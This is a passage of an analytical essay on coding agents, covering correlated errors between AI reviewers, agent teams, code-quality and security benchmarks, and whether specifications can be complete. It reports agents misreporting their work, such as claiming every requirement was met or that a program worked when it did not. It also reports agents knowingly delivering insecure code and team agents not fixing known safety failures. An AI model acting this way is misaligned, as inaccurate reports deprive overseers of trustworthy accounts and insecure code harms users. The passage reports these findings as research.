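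In Block's simplest example, a calculator that other programs use over the internet, the player reported that it had met every requirement, but it had skipped parts of the long requirements document. The coach went back to the document and found that the calculator broke the requirements in three ways. It accepted unencrypted connections, ignored a setting for rounding, and let callers reach two pages without logging in.

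Block also had six coding tools write a program for browsing the history of a software project, and its staff scored the results. The player and coach got 5 out of 5 after about three hours. Block's ordinary agent, goose, got 4.5 in about seven minutes with no coach, and the other tools got between 1 and 3. The tools didn't all use the same model, and each built the program only once, so the ranking means little. In a more informative run, Block withheld the coach's comments. The player went through four rounds of improvements, wrote tests, and reported that everything worked, but the program couldn't open a project.

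That suggests a critic can help substantially, although this evidence also comes from a single run. The critic also has to be able to use the program. An iPhone app needed far more human help than the other projects, partly because the agents were poor at operating a simulated phone.

Bun's two reviewing agents per file still let 19 regressions through. Adding reviewers would fix this only if they noticed different things.

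### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of every 100 faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses a fifth of what the first one missed, so 4 faults in 100 get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, more get past. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the share that both miss:

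p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss is no guide to the other's. For two reviewers with equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. With miss rates of 20 percent, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16:

- At a correlation of 0, both miss 4 percent of the faults.
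- At 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent.
- At 1, both miss 20 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

A second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 faults that the first one missed if their errors are independent, but only 8 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the finished programs vote on each answer. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make independent mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those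 of a trusted program.

Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

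About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' grasp of geometry, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. The shared faults they examined appeared at both universities, so using two didn't prevent the overlap. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the researchers published a reply.

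In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 versions from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages, and 48 passed the first round of tests. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two versions failed with the number to expect from independent failures:

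| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their failures were also far from independent. The three totals for agents are nearly the same, which suggests that the shared mistakes had more to do with the problem than with the programming language. Both experiments are about writing programs, but the finding is also relevant to review because a reviewer who shares the writer's misconception will probably overlook the resulting fault.

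Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors directly in 15 openly available models that judged whether simple statements about numbers were true. When the models answered in text, the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25, and both accepted 13 percent of the false statements, so agreement between two models didn't guarantee that they were right. This task is much simpler than reviewing code, and the researchers expect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

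A common remedy is to use models from different developers. In the part of the study that read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, this reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example with two reviewers, that would cut the share of faults both miss from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. The measured benefit was even less reliable: shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of the false statements with one way of reading the models, but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

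In this example, making the reviewers more accurate helps more than making their errors less correlated. If the correlation stays at 0.5 and each reviewer's miss rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, both miss the same 5.5 percent of the faults. If the miss rates stay at 20 percent and the correlation falls to 0.25, both miss the same 8 percent. But more accurate models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were both wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

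A company can't easily measure this on its own code, because it doesn't know which faults both its reviewers missed. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check: asking each model about a statement and its opposite. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. The check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers. It missed the rest because the models' answers were consistent, as correct answers would be.

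A second agent is still useful, since missing 12 percent of faults is better than missing 20 percent. These findings are not a complete argument for human reviewers, because Knight and Leveson's students shared mistakes too. None of these studies measured the correlation between an agent's misses and a person's, which would be the most useful number.

### When agents leave the checking to one another

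The calculation assumes that reviewers work just as hard when they have colleagues. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams often check less. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, that brought the average to $1,445, so the agents had to give up one of the goals.

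The researchers compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, using the same model for both in each comparison. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 36 points, and with two weaker models it was 1 and 5 points. But on a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

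The researchers then tried three kinds of review: each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. They tested each arrangement with general instructions and again with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six combinations reliably closed the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either.

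The most reliable fix was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. It also worked for most models on the news task, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they knew. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in these three respects. Each coder had kept to its own part, which is reasonable when following instructions, but this left no agent looking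 after the whole program. On the news task, these behaviors were less strongly linked to the gap between single agents and teams.

The study used only Claude models and deliberately conflicting requirements, so it measures which goal agents sacrifice, not how many bugs they overlook. It still suggests that adding reviewers can be a poor substitute for making one agent responsible for the result. StrongDM's scenarios avoid part of this problem because they always test the whole product.

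### Comparing human and AI reviewers

The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers. It cites research in which agents found the same kinds of defect that people look for, such as errors, security weaknesses and slow code. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full file, its history and all the tests. The agent can then write and test a fix, and it is equally thorough at any time.

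Developers seem less impressed with agents' review comments than with people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6 percent of agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions. The agents' suggestions that projects adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity. People also needed 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion to review AI-written code than human-written code. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), that figure comes from 278,790 review conversations. The paper also describes research showing that people who comment on agents' changes are often steering the agent rather than reviewing the code independently.

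An adoption rate doesn't show whether a reviewer was right, because developers may ignore a correct warning when an agent also raised ten trivial ones, or accept a colleague's suggestion out of politeness. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same code with known defects and count what each missed. SpecEngineeringBench ran a similar test on agents alone, and they identified only about half of the faulty functions. Without a human score on the same defects, it's hard to say whether companies' current reviewers would do better. In Luu's experience, heavy testing without code review produced better software than any workflow built on review, which suggests that human review may not be very hard to match.

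### Who answers for code that nobody has read

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises an objection that better reviewing agents wouldn't remove. The essay accepts that agents' code may turn out to be better than people's. Its concern is what happens when that code fails, and it identifies three gaps:

- **Liability.** If an access system fails because of an error that no person ever saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the seller.
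- **Disclosure.** A seller can truthfully tell a customer that agents tested the product and satisfaction was above the threshold. But no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and no audit method covers software built this way.
- **Contracts.** Sellers still use the "as is" disclaimers that they wrote for software that people had built and reviewed.

The essay also worries that nobody will know how to repair a serious failure, because engineers will have lost the habit of reading code.

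According to the StrongDM company blog, people still decide what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. This partly addresses accountability, because an investigator could trace those decisions to a person even if nobody can explain a particular line of code. A commenter on Hacker News argued that companies have never relied on programmers being reliable, but use tests, reviews and monitoring, and that the whole process needs to remove faults faster than it adds them. That is a good reply to worries about quality, but it doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong.

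The Stanford essay suggests settling the question with a warranty, which a seller confident enough to drop human review could base on satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios or the accuracy of its copied services. Nobody had offered one when the essay appeared. Insurers had no category for such software, and investors would see the warranty as taking on liability for no reason.

A warranty would compensate customers, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the failure. That would not be enough for Ewerlöf, who argues that nobody can answer for code they don't understand. It might be enough for a customer who mainly wants the losses covered and the product working again, provided that agents can find and fix the fault.

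Osmani would let agents' work go unread where checks take little effort, run often and are hard to fake. Horthy, despite the failed factory, describes a nightly job in which an agent fixes one kind of bad coding habit and proposes a change short enough to read over breakfast. Osmani would keep a person reading the code wherever a mistake would do serious harm and tests are unlikely to catch it, such as in billing and login systems. StrongDM's product is close to the login example because it manages access to other companies' systems.

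## Is the finished code secure, fast and easy to change?

A program can pass every test of its behaviour and still be unfit for production because it exposes customers' data, becomes unusably slow with a million records, crashes when many people use it at once, or is too tangled to change safely. Ordinary tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones, so they rarely catch these faults, which may leave the outputs correct.

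### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Open-source maintainers judge more than whether a change works, because they have to maintain the code they accept. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, 38 percent of its attempts passed the original programmers' tests. METR then read 15 of the agent's changes, including four that passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

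That model is long out of date, and METR was guessing what the maintainers would say. In March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest from late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and would have accepted only 68 percent of them. METR treated 68 percent as a full score, so a model that had 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent.

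Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but some broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't see this as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would.

### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode, from Cognition, turns maintainers' standards into criteria that a computer can apply. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the method, which the second version largely keeps. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which use several kinds of check:

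- Hidden tests check the program's behaviour. If a valid solution uses different names or error messages, a language model adapts the tests to fit.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code. If they pass there, they can't detect the problem that the agent was supposed to fix.
- Limits on the files and lines that the agent may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model compares the code with the maintainer's written standards for style and design.

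The maintainer marks each criterion either as a blocker, meaning a reason to refuse the change, or as a lesser sign of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Each author also tried to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution past the criteria, then wrote an unusual but valid one to check that the criteria weren't too rigid.

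In one task, a C++ project needed all its warnings to go through a new function called LOG_WARNING, which prints them to the error stream. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to the error stream. The output is correct, so no test of behaviour could catch the problem. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer considered this serious enough to block the change.

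FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released on 27 October 2026, has 43 percent more blockers than its predecessor and adds security fixes and performance work. Its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. On the previous version, Grok 4.7 was only seven points behind Opus 5.5. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its own comparison.

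The agents' code is acceptable more often than these scores suggest, because a solution can clear every blocker and still lose points. If the solutions that cleared every blocker earned 90 percent of the available points on average, a score of 45.5 percent would mean that about half of all solutions were fit to merge.

FrontierCode's tasks also leave requirements unstated on purpose, so they don't test how agents perform when the requirements are complete. Opus 4.8 would probably have sent every line of a warning through LOG_WARNING if the instructions had told it to. The standard is high even for people, and some of the code that the projects merged would presumably fail it too. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged code, and audits often revealed unusual cases that the merged code had handled badly.

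### When agents extend their own code

A single change doesn't show how easy the next one will be. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them build a program and then repeatedly add to it. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, or checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

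At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design. The agent solves a checkpoint if its program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints.

None of the 15 models solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. Agents had to infer some unusual cases from the specification, so not all of the failures were due to badly structured code. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem.

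The researchers measured structure in two ways. The first, erosion, measures how much complicated logic is concentrated in a few functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity, C, is roughly one plus the number of decisions in it, such as "if" statements. If the function has L lines, its "mass" is C × √L. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with C above 10.

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 5 × √25 = 25 each. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67, which is close to the agents' average of 0.68. The average for 473 human-maintained Python projects was 0.34.

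The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. It averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the human projects.

Erosion increased in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of the human projects. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, as the agent added nearly identical code for each new option instead of writing a shared helper function.

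Other evidence about the structure of agents' code is similar. Yang and colleagues found that models on ProgramBench tended to write single-file programs with long functions. In an earlier post, Orlanski says that Claude Opus 4.6 copied and pasted code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both produced "god functions", which do far too many jobs.

Newer models have improved in some respects. The table combines the human averages with results from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page.

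| Code | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects | Not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
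| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra's code at extra-high effort was less verbose than the average human project. The comparison is rough, because the list of wasteful patterns on the leaderboard is now longer than the one in the original study. Erosion is still well above the human average. Both Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote better-structured code at higher effort, but it cost about three to four times as much.

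Telling agents which bad habits to avoid also helps. It cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the model also solved fewer checkpoints, 9.2 percent instead of 14.8. For most models tested, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, so an agent may start with a cleaner program and still have the same problems a few features later.

It is less certain how much messy code affects agents' later work. Agents passed the core tests at 65 percent of first checkpoints and 36 percent of last ones. The messy code may have caused the drop, or the later features may be harder. An experiment would separate these explanations by asking agents to add the same feature to a tidy version and a tangled version of the same program.

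### Security flaws in working programs

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a security experiment in which agents were given the same task in two copies of real C and C++ projects. One copy contained secure code similar to what the agent had to write, while in the other copy that similar code had a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The researchers then ran an attack against the code the agent wrote.

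All five models wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. The share of attempts that compiled and resisted the attack fell by 35 percentage points on average, and from 91 to 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, Sol looked at a similar file and included a safety check only when that file had one.

The effect was much smaller when agents wrote separate web applications next to existing ones. Compared with having no existing applications present, insecure ones lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. In the C and C++ tasks, the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the job, which may be why they copied more of it.

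An existing vulnerability can therefore lead agents to write similar ones. When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 70 percent of cases, so a separate review step would catch many of these mistakes. But according to *PRECEPT* (2026), agents often reintroduce the same type of vulnerability in later sessions, and published secure-coding principles don't reliably prevent this.

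*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a specification describes the required functions in detail but never mentions security. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one. Each vulnerability had three tasks, which required the agent to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests checked that the program worked, and others attacked it while it ran.

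Six leading models produced working code on 74 to 91 percent of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25 percent. For 56 percent of the tasks, none of the six models wrote a secure solution.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports data from uploaded files in YAML, a text format. It used a common YAML reader with its default settings, which meant an attacker could upload a file that created objects of their choosing inside the program. Kimi wrote 33 checks and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe setting and passed all the tests.

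These results don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because the benchmark consists entirely of flaws from real projects and the original code would have scored zero. Agents sometimes repeat those flaws from memory. Security experts who read 20 failed runs from each model found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code along with its vulnerability.

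The specifications also didn't ask for secure code, which production software needs. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 25 to 46 percent, with little change in how often its programs worked. Two other models rose to about 38 percent, and a fourth barely improved. The added sentence helped with flaws that careful coding can prevent, such as unsafe handling of file paths, but did little for rules that depend on how people will use the program, such as which data a response may reveal. For example, agents can't work out from the code alone that a receptionist may see a patient's appointment but not the diagnosis.

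### Applications that people have put online

Benchmarks use selected flaws, so they can't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are in practice. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source programs in which agents had written at least 90 percent of the code, then randomly chose 200 from the web applications that were already online. They used AI auditors to search each one for vulnerabilities and counted a flaw only if two researchers agreed that an attacker could exploit it.

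They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91 percent of the applications had at least one. About two-thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. The most common type let people see or do things they shouldn't. In one example, an agent left a note to add password checking to a login page later, and the application went online without it.

Many of these applications probably had no proper specification, tests or review, so the 91 percent figure describes careless use of agents and says little about the claim. There is also no matching group of applications written by people. A second experiment in the study is more relevant because it changed the instructions. The researchers took 70 of the flaws, restored each program to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again:

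- With a short, non-expert prompt, the flaw came back in 26 percent of runs.
- When the prompt also asked for code "ready for production", it came back in 11 percent.
- With a detailed prompt full of technical instructions, it came back in 46 percent.

The researchers suggest that agents followed the detailed prompts more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. This is a problem for the claim, which assumes that more exact instructions produce better software. A complete specification would include security rules as well as technical detail, but one that is exact about everything except security may be worse than a short one. The experiment used a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for all three prompts. It tested only flaws that an agent had already introduced once, so the rates don't apply to code in general.

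In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. A harness could block the work until the agent has dealt with any risk it named.

### Speed and heavy use

Slow code is easy to miss because tests usually use small amounts of data. Suppose a program finds duplicate customers by comparing every record with every other. At a billion comparisons a second, 1,000 records need about a million comparisons and take a thousandth of a second. A million records need about a trillion comparisons and take 17 minutes, though the answers are still correct. Carlini's compiler also passed its tests but produced slow programs.

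Heavy use can also expose faults in how a program handles simultaneous changes. If two waiters add a dish to the same bill at the same moment, both copies of the program may read the old total, and the second to save then overwrites the first, so one dish is missing from the bill. A test that makes one change at a time will never reveal this. In the security benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that many of Qwen3.8-Max's failures involved slow code or simultaneous operations. Examples included code whose running time grew with the square of its input size, and deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for one another forever.

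Agents can do well on such problems when solving them is the stated goal. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents and experienced engineers had to redesign the live editing system of Proof, a document tool that had crashed repeatedly and kept users from their work. The two engineers scored 89 and 96, and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, and the slightly older Opus 4.7 scored only 33.5. The benchmark covers a single program and measures how well an agent can rewrite it as a senior engineer would, not how well the agent can keep it running for a year. But such a large gap between models released close together is a reason not to assume that agents will never be able to make software reliable.

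### Which qualities a specification can state

If these qualities can be part of the specification, the claim's conditions could cover them. Some are much easier to write down than others.

| Quality | What a specification can state | What is hard to state |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A time limit for a given amount of data on a given machine | How real users' data will differ from the test data |
| Reliability under load | A number of simultaneous users and an acceptable rate of errors | Combinations of failures that nobody expects |
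| Security | Who may see or do what, and how to treat untrusted input | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Ease of change | Limits on duplication and function size, and changes already planned | Changes that nobody has planned |

Speed and load requirements are the easiest to test because they can be stated as numbers. "Answer 95 percent of requests within 200 milliseconds while 10,000 people are connected" leaves little room for interpretation, although somebody has to build a realistic test of it. Many security rules can also be tested, but somebody has to think of each one. For example, a tester can check the rule "Only people at the table can open the bill" by trying to open another table's bill.

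Ease of change is harder to specify than security or speed. A team can forbid functions with a complexity above 10, but an agent can comply by splitting one complicated function into eight that can only be understood together. The team wants future changes to be easy and safe, but it doesn't yet know what those changes will be. FrontierCode's maintainers could write criteria for good design only because each criterion applied to one particular change.

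### Replacing code instead of maintaining it

The software engineer Chad Fowler argues that being easy to change matters less once agents can regenerate code from its specification. Many companies already replace a faulty server with a fresh copy built from a written description instead of repairing it. If teams replaced code the same way, nobody would have to understand or extend a tangled program. The team would update the specification, have agents write a new version, run the tests and delete the old code.

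Rewriting the code from its specifications for each version would avoid the gradual decline that Orlanski and colleagues measured, since no version would build on old code. It can also be cheap for small libraries like those in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, though not for a program the size of Carlini's compiler. SlopCodeBench doesn't compare an agent that extends its old code at each checkpoint with one that starts again from the combined specifications, which would test the idea directly.

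Stored data is harder to replace than code. Suppose the bill splitter saves every bill, and an early version lost a cent when three people split $100.00. A regenerated version might check that the shares add up to the total, as the specification requires, and therefore fail to open thousands of old bills. It might also save amounts in dollars where the old version used cents. A team can prevent both problems by specifying the storage format and testing each new version on a copy of the real data, but the specification then has to describe past versions' mistakes as well as the intended behaviour.

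Other people's programs also depend on details that the specification leaves open. The bill splitter's specification requires an error for zero people but doesn't specify the wording. If a restaurant's accounting program looks for the words "no diners" and the new version prints "invalid number of people", the accounting program stops working, even though both versions of the bill splitter meet the specification. An engineer editing the old code would probably leave that message alone, while an agent writing a new program has no reason to use the same words. The more often a team regenerates its code, the more often users face accidental changes like this.

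The business may need behaviour that nobody documented. The old till's service charge for parties of eight appears only in its code, so deleting the code would remove the charge. Recording the old program's outputs before deleting it can preserve such rules, but only for the inputs that somebody tries. Even Bun's agents, which could read all of the old source code, lost some of its behaviour.

Each regeneration can also introduce security flaws by chance. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, each combination of flaw and setup had three identical runs, and in 22 percent of the combinations the flaw came back in some runs but not in others. A team with a secure version could change one sentence in the specification about the colour of a button and get an insecure version back. The remedy is to keep a test for every vulnerability the team has found. Over the years, people or agents have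 to maintain those tests and the notes about old data and users' habits, with the same risk of duplication and contradiction as in the code.

Fowler's argument is therefore strongest for small components with fixed interfaces, thorough tests and no stored data. A parser like JustHTML fits that description, and a team could replace it without changing the rest of a product. The argument is weakest for a system like payroll, where the records go back decades and other departments rely on the exact layout of a report.

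## Can a specification be complete, and is it easier to write than the program?

A team that keeps its specification and throws away its code, as Fowler suggests, still has to write the specification and keep it up to date. If that takes as much work as writing the program, agents would save little labour even if they could write production software on their own.

### A specification that reads like code

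The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a specification becomes code once it is detailed enough. Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for Symphony and suggests that readers have their own agents build the program from it. But much of the specification is already close to code. It lists the fields of data records with their types, and it includes a whole start-up routine in pseudocode.

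One passage specifies how long Symphony waits before it retries a failed job. The delay in milliseconds is the smaller of 10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1) and a maximum, normally 300,000. The first five delays are therefore 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and all later ones are 300. The rule would be about as long in Python, and longer and easier to misread in ordinary English.

Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to become code or something very like it. Gonzalez tested Symphony's specification by asking Claude Code to build the program from it in Haskell. Although the specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

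One failed build is weak evidence, and other attempts have gone better. Claude built a working agent from StrongDM's Attractor specification, and the best agents solved most SWE-AGI tasks when given published standards and a small share of the tests. In TestSuiteBench, Opus 5's programs passed most of the reference tests, although the specifications typically had fewer words than the original programs had lines. A specification can evidently be much shorter than a program and still convey most of its behaviour.

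However, Egashira and colleagues had to repair those specifications repeatedly, and the specifications described finished programs, so somebody had already decided what each program should do. A team building a new program has to make those decisions itself, and the length of the final document is a poor measure of that work.

### Deciding what to build

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of software into essence and accidents. The essence is a program's interlocking concepts, such as its data, its rules and the relations between them. The accidents are the difficulties of expressing those concepts in a programming language and running them on a machine. Brooks thought the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

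This limits how much a better way of writing code can help. If accidental work takes a share *a* of the effort, removing all of it makes a project 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. If half the effort is accidental, the project goes twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths of the effort to be accidental, but Brooks believed the conceptual work already took most of the time.

Brooks also discussed "automatic programming", in which a computer produces a program from a statement of the problem. He agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that people usually have to specify the method of solution as well. He noted exceptions such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts know many methods for solving it, but he found it hard to imagine how automatic programming could extend from these cases to ordinary software.

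Coding agents have extended it a long way. The agents in SWE-AGI chose their own methods for parsing web pages and solving logic puzzles. Brooks also counted design and testing as part of the essence, and agents now do much of both, so the essence is no longer just the work that people have to do.

Brooks's argument about requirements has held up better. He believed that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have built and tried some versions of it. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), Swartout and Balzer had already rejected the idea that a team should finish the specification before starting the program. In *Specification and Transformation* (1984), a report from Balzer's research group, Feather gives one reason: people discover things while implementing a specification that lead them to change it.

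For example, the bill splitter's specification allows any number of people. Suppose a programmer connects the program to the restaurant's card terminal and learns that the terminal accepts at most 12 payments per bill, which nobody could have discovered by rereading the specification. The specification now needs either a limit or a rule for larger groups.

Agents make it easier to learn this way because they can build small programs quickly. A team can try a version, correct the specification and have agents build it again. But if the specification becomes complete only after several rounds, people are still involved for much of the project, and the claim that agents can write software on their own would apply mainly to the last round.

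### What a specification can leave open

The best reply to Gonzalez is that a specification can leave open details that the program must settle. In the earlier notation, S(x) contains every acceptable output for an input x, while the program produces just one of them. Feather describes Gist, a formal specification language designed to allow this freedom. A specifier can require a message to travel "by any route which will deliver it" and leave the choice of route to whoever writes the program.

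Suppose a program involves 200 independent yes-or-no choices, and its users care about 40 of them. The code has to settle all 200, but a specification that settles those 40 is complete for the users' purposes, even though 2¹⁶⁰ different combinations of choices would satisfy it. Such a specification is much shorter than the code, but the difficulty in writing it is knowing which 40 choices matter.

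For a small task such as sorting a list, a complete specification fits in one sentence: the result contains exactly the same items as the input, in ascending order. Any sorting program is longer than that, and the fast ones are much longer. But it is easy to leave out the requirement that the items stay the same. *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates property-based testing with a check that each item in the result is no larger than the next, and a function that always returned an empty list would pass it.

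In a Lobsters discussion of *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, one commenter argued that stating a system's properties is often easier than implementing them, and others compared this to checking whether a number is prime. Another replied that checking one number is easy, but checking that an algorithm always generates primes may be as hard as writing the algorithm. That is a good objection to relying on checks, but the requirement that every output be prime is still easy to write down.

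On Marc's Blog, Brooker (2025) argues that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Customers and product managers sometimes provide a precise document, but more often something fuzzy and incomplete, and programmers turn it into software. If writing software required a complete specification, human teams couldn't do it either.

This is a convincing reply to the idea that natural language can't specify software, but it gives less support to the claim, which assumes that the specification is complete. Human programmers fill in missing details partly by asking questions and using their knowledge of the business, and an agent may not be able to do either.

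### The decisions behind a password reset

An agent could build a feature from just the one-line requirement "Users who forget their password can reset it by email", but it would have to make many decisions that the sentence leaves open.

Two recent papers suggest ways to sort these details. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* classifies each detail as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or still open. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) studies open choices that have two defensible answers. It represents each choice with two working programs, one for each answer, and treats neither as wrong. The table applies both ideas to the password reset.
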